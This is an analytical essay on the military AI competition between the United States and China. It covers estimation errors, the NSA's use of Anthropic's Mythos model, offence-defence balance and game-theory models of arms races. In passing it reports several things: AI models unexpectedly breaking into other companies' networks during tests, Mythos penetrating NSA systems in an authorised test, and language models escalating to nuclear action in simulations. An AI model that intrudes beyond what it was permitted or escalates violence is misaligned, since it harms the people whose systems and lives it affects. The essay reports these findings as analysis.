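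Seven or eight months is a fair estimate of the gap in general capability in spring 2026. The estimate may already be out of date, since CFR suggested that the gap was widening as American firms used AI to speed up their research.

### From a test score to military power

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) states that "military predominance is a derivative of AI model supremacy". It concedes that a leading model is only a necessary condition, and that armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy it. This matters more than Elbaum allows, because a lead can shrink, vanish or grow at every stage between benchmark testing and use in combat.

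Benchmarks mostly measure mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do military work such as picking a submarine out of sonar noise. Developers may also have trained on questions that resemble the test, which would inflate the score.

A country's best model may not be the one its soldiers use. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China has models it does not release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to waive restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

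A military also has to make the model useful, which takes clean data, secure computers and connections to equipment that was not designed for AI. Suppose China's models trail America's by seven months, and the American military takes 24 months to put a new model into service while the PLA takes 12. American troops would be using technology 24 months behind the American frontier and Chinese troops technology 19 months behind it, which would put the Chinese five months ahead. If both militaries took 24 months, the Americans would keep their seven-month lead. The Cipher Brief's conclusion that such a lead is "effectively meaningless" because armed forces take years to absorb AI therefore holds only if they absorb it at different speeds.

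Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, and in combat an enemy will try to cut that connection. A drone that has lost its link depends on whatever small model fits on its own chip, and a country can lead in very large models without leading in small ones. Even a system that works may soon be countered. In Ukraine, both sides have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

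For these reasons, the PLA could be ahead of the American military in one use of AI and years behind in another, even if the gap between commercial models is seven months.

### The American threat assessment of March 2026

The US intelligence agencies were cautious about these steps in public. The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The assessment credited China with a large pool of talent, extensive datasets, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. These contribute to AI capability but don't measure what the PLA can do with it.

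The agencies judged that the PLA was "probably" making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would use to seize Taiwan and to deter or defeat American intervention. They did not say how much of that progress involved AI. Elsewhere they counted more than 3,000 foreign missiles that could strike the United States, projected more than 16,000 by 2035, and put Russia's Arctic icebreaker fleet at 42. They gave no comparable figure for Chinese military AI, perhaps because they keep such a figure secret, or perhaps because nobody has settled what to count.

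Journalists made the assessment sound firmer than it was. Defense One ran the headline *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), although much of the AI section is about economic competition and keeping humans in control of machines. The Cipher Brief wrote that the agencies had described a "coordinated, national-level strategy" and then immediately discussed Chinese drone swarms, but the AI section does not use that phrase or mention drone swarms.

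The agencies also wrote that America's lead in AI was driving other powers to build their own AI industries. They wrote little more on this point, though they used the term "security dilemma" in their section on space, where they predicted that making American satellites safer would encourage rivals to develop new weapons against those satellites.

### What the PLA asks for and complains about

Purchasing notices offer the most detailed public view of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200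 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter satellites. The PLA also wanted software to support commanders' decisions, partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. This looks like an organisation trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. The researchers could not tell whether any project produced a working system. Their total is also hard to interpret, because their definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing. Other scholars cannot easily check the total because the notices are no longer online.

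Contract awards are somewhat better evidence of adoption, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 awards from the same two years to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing PLA ties still led. McFaul and Bresnick use procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* to argue for restrictions on chips. These documents show that the PLA wants American chips, but not how much worse its systems would be without them.

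Chinese defence experts are often unimpressed by their own side's progress. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. Writers from a naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others said that exercises were too unlike war to provide good training data, and that some units did not share their data. Writers also criticised Chinese sensors, and a few complained that the computers available for combining sensor data were not powerful enough. Nearly all the articles appeared before the American chip controls of October 2022, so they provide little evidence about the effect of those controls.

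Many authors also worried that commanders would not understand why an AI system had recommended an attack, that an enemy could tamper with its training data, and that errors could kill civilians or start a war by accident. At least one urged caution about any use of military AI, although most still favoured developing it.

Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead, while American officials feared that China might overtake them. Each group knows the faults of its own systems from experience but learns about the other side's systems from announcements and publicised tests, which would be enough to make both feel behind. The Chinese complaints are an imperfect guide to the PLA's capability, because some authors had no access to secret programmes, censorship may have removed the harshest criticism, and Bresnick deliberately chose articles about problems. The articles are also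 several years old, and AI changes quickly.

### The Reuters finding of July 2026

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 31 July 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review concerned distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a powerful one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost and can run on a private network.

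Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that sorts social media posts.

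This evidence is better than most of what analysts have, because the researchers described their own work to a Chinese professional audience and in some cases named the American model they used. Analysts therefore don't have to infer use from a purchase. The researchers may have exaggerated their results, but they had little obvious reason to invent a dependence on American technology.

The papers are weaker evidence of capability. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model Anthropic released in early 2024, so neither was close to the frontier by 2026. The two examples in the Reuters story that sound most like weapons are a PLA university's image model for drones and a target-recognition model that the Academy of Military Sciences tried in simulated naval operations. Both involved distillation, but Reuters did not name an American source model for either. A research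 paper also does not show that any unit put a system into service.

An earlier Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), had the same limits. It reported that PLA-linked researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's openly available Llama model. The developers said it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, and a Meta executive wondered what they had actually achieved.

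The documents show that Chinese military researchers use American models when they find them useful. Cheung thinks the researchers are systematically capturing the models' reasoning. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of a data company, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and does not make the user independent of frontier AI. Both claims could be true, and a few selected capabilities may be all the user needs for a narrow military task.

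### The bomber and missile gaps

American intelligence made two well-known errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s, and historians can compare both with what the Soviet Union actually built.

In July 1955, new Soviet heavy bombers flew past the crowd at an air show near Moscow. By the usual account, the same few aircraft circled out of sight and flew past again, so foreign observers counted some of them twice. American analysts combined such sightings with estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and projected 500 or more heavy bombers by about 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July, American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed far fewer heavy bombers than the estimates implied. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200.

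Attention moved to missiles after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence officials projected in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he would not reveal the secret photographs that gave him reason to. American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was smaller.

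The error helped to justify a very large American missile force. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if officials had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He still thought the decisions were reasonable given what officials knew at the time.

Better photographs ended both scares because analysts can count bombers and launchers. Military AI gives them nothing similar to count. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and the cooling equipment gives some idea of how much power it uses, but the picture does not show whether the chips inside are doing military or commercial work. A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI could therefore last longer than either scare did. The comparison has limits, since people remember these two cases because the estimates were so wrong.

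### Why estimates run high

Military planners have good reason to assume the worst, because underestimating a rival may lose a war, while overestimating it wastes money. So they tend to ask what the rival could do and then plan as though it will. The bomber estimates went wrong because analysts treated what Soviet factories could build as a guide to what Moscow would order. An analyst would repeat the mistake by treating the PLA's request for a system to control 80 aircraft as evidence that it had one.

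Budget interests also bias estimates. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the new American ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower figures. The services were not necessarily lying, since people with little evidence can honestly settle on the number that suits them.

Claims by suppliers and developers can also push estimates up. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours, according to The Decoder. The claim covers the system's speed but not the quality of its analyses. An American company that wants a Pentagon contract has reason to repeat such a claim without asking whether the analyses are any good.

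### Why estimates run low

Secrecy can hide a programme until it succeeds. In 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August. A government that hides its best AI model could cause a similar surprise, so Perez's warning about unreleased Chinese models is reasonable. But it would be a mistake to assume that a rival has the capability one fears most just because its actual capability is unknown.

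Contempt can also lead a country to underestimate its rival. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Claire Chennault, an American adviser to China's air force, sent home reports of a fast and agile new Japanese fighter, the Zero. Many American officers did not believe that Japan could build such an aircraft, and their pilots found out in combat that it had.

Analysts can also overcorrect after exaggerating a threat. In the 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American analysts repeatedly forecast fewer Soviet intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. The inflated warnings of the 1950s were therefore a poor guide to the errors in estimates made only a few years later.

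The Reuters documents show that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, but not how much of China's progress this explains. Assuming that they only copy could repeat the error over the Zero. It would imply that China will always be somewhat behind and that American officials can protect their lead by stopping the copying. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation, and credited its own innovations. In January 2026, researchers at China's Army Engineering University published a method for protecting models from being copied, which suggests that they think Chinese models are worth copying.

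## Why defensive and offensive AI programmes are hard to tell apart

A government with an accurate estimate of its rival's AI would still have to work out what the AI was for. A state that wants only to protect itself and a state that plans an attack may buy the same model and run it on the same chips. The danger then depends largely on two of the conditions Jervis named. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper. The other is distinguishability, meaning how far an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one.

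### Jervis's four combinations

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds. The last column adds the uses of military AI that seem to fit each world best in 2026.

| Can observers tell defence from offence? | Who has the advantage? | Jervis's prediction | Closest uses of military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Attacker | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, arms races are likely, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first | Cyber operations; decision support in a fast crisis |
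| No | Defender | A milder security dilemma. Each side can become safer without making the other much less safe | Drones near a front line; decision support when staff have time to check it |
| Yes | Attacker | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's purchases give warning | Long-range attack drones, to some extent |
| Yes | Defender | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Fixed defences against drones |

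Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. Before the First World War, European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. Jervis judged that the technology of the day favoured defence. If leaders had understood this, Germany and France could both have been secure behind strong fortifications.

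Analysts also have to say which kind of attack they mean. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. At a ratio of 3 to 1, an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million. This definition works for an invasion but not for a cyberattack, which takes no territory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that each objective and form of conflict has its own balance. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI in general favours attackers.

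### Cyber operations and the NSA's use of Mythos

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read a protected file. To find one, a person or an AI model looks for places where a program might fail and tests them. This work is the same whether the aim is to repair the program or break into it. A defender then tells the software's maker, who issues a repair called a patch, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret. Rival states also use some of the same commercial software, so a flaw that an agency finds in its own country's networks may let it break into a rival's.

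The US National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to protect American military networks and spies on foreign ones. In 2026 it began using Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, although the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company.

Public accounts of the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model changed. In April, Axios reported that the agency was using it to scan its own systems for flaws, according to 24tv.ua's *АНБ применяет новую ИИ-модель Mythos против Ирана и Китая*. In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, but it was unclear whether they took part in active operations.

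In August, The New York Times described both defensive and offensive uses of Mythos (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*). Senior NSA officials argued that without the model they would find it far more difficult to locate and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. Current and former officials also said the agency was testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* lists the countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The two newspapers differ on how far the NSA had gone, since testing whether a model could break into a network is different from using it to do so.

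A recently departed senior official told Sanger and colleagues that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase makes sense if Mythos is a weapon and rivals have something similar or soon will, but it is an odd way to describe giving up a repair tool. The official may have had both uses in mind, and this overlap is the main reason defensive and offensive programmes are hard to tell apart. The United States could keep Mythos for repairs and forbid its use against foreign networks, but foreign governments could not check whether the NSA obeyed the rule.

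Suppose a Chinese analyst learns that the NSA has acquired Mythos. The United States might want it out of fear, to protect American networks, or out of aggression, to break into Chinese ones. If the United States would be equally likely to acquire Mythos whichever motive it had, the news should not change the analyst's view of American motives. But the analyst should raise their estimate of American capability, because the NSA can now find flaws in Chinese networks faster, which gives China more to fear.

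Other signs would help only a little. If the NSA reported many flaws to software makers, the analyst still would not know how many others it kept back. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it, but they make most of those decisions in secret. An American intruder in a Chinese network would be clear evidence of offensive use, but the purpose could be spying, early warning of an attack or preparation for sabotage, because the same access serves all three.

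Even a pause may not signal restraint. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the AI model Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Foreign governments had little reason to see this as a concession to them.

Some foreign readers heard mainly about the offensive side. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, carried a headline about secret NSA tests of Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but the headline did not mention the repair of American systems. One headline on a trade site doesn't show what Russian officials think, though they have more reason than most to worry about the offensive side.

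### When more searching helps the defender

If both sides get much better at finding flaws, it is not obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of this problem. It concerns zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* of them at random and repairs them, and neither can find more than *N*. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero days:

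*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two sides search it equally hard. If each finds 10, they will rarely find the same ones, and the attacker can expect to hold 9 zero days, flaws the defender has not found. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once the defender has found most of the flaws.

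The number of flaws an attacker has to find also rises steeply as the defender repairs the last few. When the defender has repaired 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has to find 2 to expect one that still works. When the defender has repaired 90, the attacker has to find 10, and at 99 the attacker has to find all 100.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers add some with almost every new version. The defender can find nearly all the flaws only if it finds them faster than developers add them. In the model, finding a flaw also counts as fixing it. In practice, a hospital or water company may take months to install a patch, and in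 the meantime the patch can show an attacker where the flaw is.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most defenders are still far from complete coverage. According to 24tv.ua, Mythos can find thousands of critical flaws that had gone unnoticed. Letem světem Applem's *AI prolomila systémy NSA během několika hodin?* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as saying that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The remark is second-hand, and the Czech technology outlet adds that the model worked with other specialised tools in a closed test environment. If the report is roughly right, an agency with far more money and expertise than a hospital had left most of its systems open to an attacker with this tool.

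Commercial networks have also been vulnerable. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during tests.

None of this disproves the more hopeful half of the model. The NSA test measured how vulnerable the systems were before anyone repaired the flaws Mythos found. A better test would run Mythos again after the repairs and measure how long it took to break in, if it still could. Defenders are also getting the tools. Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos to 150 organisations in 15 countries by June, and President Trump's clearinghouse should help to coordinate repairs. DiMolfetta reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. A small, well-maintained military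 network could reach nearly complete coverage years before a national power grid does.

Cyber operations currently seem to fall in the "doubly dangerous" category of Jervis's table, where attack has the advantage over defence and the two are hard to tell apart. Better coverage could shift the advantage to defence and make the security dilemma milder, but an attacker's search would still look like a defender's.

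Unequal access to tools for finding software flaws makes the security dilemma worse for the country that is behind. Suppose the United States and China each use their own software, with 100 flaws in each. American searchers can find 50 flaws in either system, and Chinese searchers can find 10. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the United States can expect to hold 45 zero days in Chinese systems, and China 5 in American ones. Americans could accurately describe their better tools as protection, while Chinese officials could just as accurately say that those tools leave China at a ninefold disadvantage.

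### Drones and the defences against them

A drone is easier to judge than a search for software flaws because observers can photograph it, and its range, size and payload show roughly what it can reach. A fixed jammer or gun beside an airfield cannot threaten anyone who stays away, so it is about as harmless as the window bars in Jervis's example of a householder. Fixed counter-drone systems are therefore the best candidate for a defence that makes nobody else less safe.

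The distinction between defensive and offensive systems weakens once the equipment can move. A jammer on a truck can protect an advancing column as well as a retreating one, and an interceptor drone may be able to carry a bomb instead. Defensive and offensive systems also share much of their software. A program that recognises an approaching drone differs from one that recognises a tank mainly in its training images, and developers can change the program without altering the aircraft.

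The balance between attack and defence depends on what the attacker is trying to do. In Ukraine, small drones have made it dangerous to move vehicles or gather troops near the front, which makes it harder for either army to take ground. These drones therefore seem to favour the defender, although an observer cannot easily tell which side means to advance. Long-range drones seem to favour the attacker, because a country has far more refineries, power stations and airfields than it can guard, and the attacker can choose the least protected one. An observer can tell from their range that they can strike deep inside another country, but not why their owner wants to do so. Ukraine, for example, has used them against Russia's economy while defending itself from a Russian invasion.

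Defenders may do better as both sides acquire more forces. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, a front has ten points, there is room for one unit of force at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two units in total, the defender can cover every point with only 0.2 units. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each side has five units, the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can send there, so nothing gets through.

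Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defence against drone swarms might follow this pattern, but that missile defence probably would not. For drones, the outcome depends largely on whether interceptors become cheap enough to put almost everywhere. The defender would also need to keep an advantage at each point, which is hard to count on when countermeasures appear as quickly as they have in Ukraine.

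### Decision support for commanders

Observers have almost no way to tell whether software that helps commanders choose a plan is meant for defence or attack, because a program that plans the defence of an island needs much the same maps, force lists and estimates of the enemy as one that plans its capture. Even the buyer may not have decided how it will use the software.

Who gains from software that detects preparations for an attack probably depends on how much time there is. Surprise is one of an attacker's main advantages, so early warning should help the defender, provided that staff can check it. In a fast crisis, the same software may persuade each side that it has to act first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders, reports fears that AI will reduce the time available for decisions.

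An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how quickly a harmless-looking tool can contribute to the use of force. During the war with Iran, the American military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to intercept it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynetnews). Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

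CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, no sensible weapons classification would have listed this chatbot as offensive. Beijing would have seen only armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship, with no way to tell a clerical error from a decision to confront China. Biddle stresses that the people the model misled were supervising it directly. People also caught the mistake, though only shortly before the boarding.

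Experiments with language models give another reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. The simulations had no real consequences and used models from before 2026, so they are weak evidence of what a staff officer with a current system would do.

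Better analysis can also weaken a rival's defences without any new weapon. Jervis thought missile submarines eased the nuclear arms race because one side's submarines did not threaten the other's, so neither had to respond when the other built more. This reasoning holds only while submarines are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, and navies have sensors by 2040 that planners had not expected until much later. A navy might want those sensors to protect merchant ships from attack, but they could also help it find the submarines a rival relies on for retaliation.

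*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such efforts. It adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Cold War arms control relied heavily on objects that inspectors could see or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, so inspectors could check compliance without opening the missile.

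Researchers can study the numbers inside an AI model, but they cannot yet determine conclusively what it will do, let alone what its owner wants it for. A model that refuses to help with attacks may help after a few days of further training. A treaty that limited each side to 50 copies of a model would mean little, because an engineer can make another copy in minutes.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that one side may have secretly broken into the other's networks before a confrontation, so that both expect to win. A government cannot correct this false confidence by revealing the breach, because the other side would then fix the vulnerability. A government can usually display missiles, by contrast, without losing them.

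The speed of AI development makes negotiation even harder. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that nuclear weapons developed over decades under government control, while private companies are developing AI quickly. Companies might be selling quite different systems by the time diplomats agreed on a definition of a dangerous model.

### What could make intentions more visible

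Governments can try confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's forces. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, but that states could begin with these measures. States would need a willing partner and, in democracies, some public support. Sanger and colleagues report that some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of AI arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told them that China seemed more interested in this than in talks on nuclear arms or missile defence, perhaps because it knows it is behind.

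The easiest measure is for each state to declare what it uses military AI for. A declaration can prevent some honest misunderstandings, and it gives other governments something to check later behaviour against. But an aggressor can sign the same declaration. If the NSA had declared in April that it used Mythos only to scan its own systems, the June reports would have given other governments little reason to believe its next declaration.

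Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. The NSA could report every flaw that Mythos finds in widely used software, giving up a possible way into foreign networks with each report. But according to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, a state that wants to prove its peaceful motives must often make itself more vulnerable to possible aggressors. An agency that gave up its access to Chinese military networks might miss the warning of an attack. China would also have to trust that the NSA had reported every flaw.

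Scholars disagree about whether signals of this kind can work. Defensive realists think that a state can reveal its motives through its choice of forces. Offensive realists consider this a "doomed hope" because of the incentives that aggressors face (Blagden 2021, *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*). The offensive realists have the better case in cyber operations, because a state can show which software flaws it has reported but cannot show that it has kept no others secret.

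A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is narrower and easier to make. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side loses little by promising this, because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

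The promise of human control also doesn't cover the steps before the decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that American plans to use AI to link command systems include nuclear command and communications. A president who decided alone, in ten minutes, based on a warning assembled by software would satisfy the agreement, and the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship were in control in the same sense.

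Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, measure electricity use and compare both with what the owner had declared, so they might notice undeclared chips. To learn what the chips were doing, however, they would have to look at the work itself, which might include commercial secrets, private data or intelligence. Few governments would let a rival's experts do that in a building the rival might later want to attack or break into. Inspectors would also miss the small models that run on a drone's own chip. Even if they saw a search for software vulnerabilities, they could not tell whether the owner meant to repair the flaws or exploit them.

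A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. It could show a sudden build-up at a military site and would be less intrusive than inspecting the work itself. But the register would start with a large gap. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States alone has more than five million graphics processors dedicated to AI, and smuggled chips would be missing from the list. Chinese manufacturers also make their own chips, so the register would work only if Beijing reported them honestly. Even a complete register would be of limited help if an armed force rented computing power from a commercial cloud, because the same chip might screen drone video and later answer a student's questions.

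## Models of when fear of a rival produces a race

Inspectors could see only a little of a rival's military AI, so a government usually has to decide whether to arm without knowing what the rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when this uncertainty is enough to make the government arm.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

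Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new military AI system or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to one state, and the other state values the outcomes in the same way.

| What the state does | If the rival holds back | If the rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Arms | 3 | 2 |

In the game called a stag hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though each could leave to chase a hare. Jervis used the story in 1978 to explain why states that prefer peace may still arm.

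Suppose a state gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth *p* + 2, so holding back is better only when *p* exceeds 2/3. A state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint should arm, since arming is worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4. The rival faces the same payoffs, so two states that both want restraint can still both arm and get 2 each instead of 4.

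Doubt about a rival's motives makes it harder for a state to be confident enough to hold back. Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that the other is greedy and will arm whatever happens. A security-seeking rival will hold back only if it trusts the first state. For the overall chance that the rival holds back to reach the required two-thirds, the first state must be about 83% sure that a security-seeking rival would trust it. If it puts the chance of greed above one-third, it should arm, even if the rival is harmless.

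If the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5, arming is worth 3*p* + 2, and restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains 1 by arming. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Reassurance cannot solve it, because neither state is arming out of doubt about the other. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of 2 for arming alone, which would turn the game back into a stag hunt.

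Whether a rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt also affects how a build-up looks from outside. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each state arms whatever the other does, so an observer could easily mistake the build-up for parallel modernisation, although both states would gain from an enforceable agreement. In a stag hunt, one state's restraint can persuade the other to hold back too.

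### What decides between the two games

Whether fear of a rival produces a race depends mainly on how much a state gains by arming alone. It gains a lot if the advantage is large and lasting or if it wants to dominate its rival, and less if the technology might harm its owner or the rival can soon copy it. Glaser's greedy and security-seeking states therefore differ partly in their payoffs.

A state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back if being caught unarmed would do it less harm. In the stag hunt, if good defences raise the payoff for being caught unarmed from 0 to 1, the confidence needed falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Cheap interceptors against drones could have this effect, since a state that already has them loses less if it misjudges its rival.

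Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the dividing line for a race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military work. In their model, the first country to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

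(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If, for example, *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 2, they are in a stag hunt, and each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so.

The result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. A country that expects its rival to accelerate may as well accelerate too, however terrible the shared harm, because holding back would not reduce it. Abraham and colleagues accept that the result could change if a second racer added to the danger.

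*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. An American official might want to race because they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same belief implies that the race would be extremely dangerous, since it could lead to a great-power war, loss of control of the AI, or damage to liberal democracy.

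This argument is much weaker for most of the military AI that governments buy today. A faulty logistics planner mainly harms the army that uses it, and a better drone gives its owner an advantage without putting humanity at risk. States buying such systems may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than states thinking about superintelligence are.

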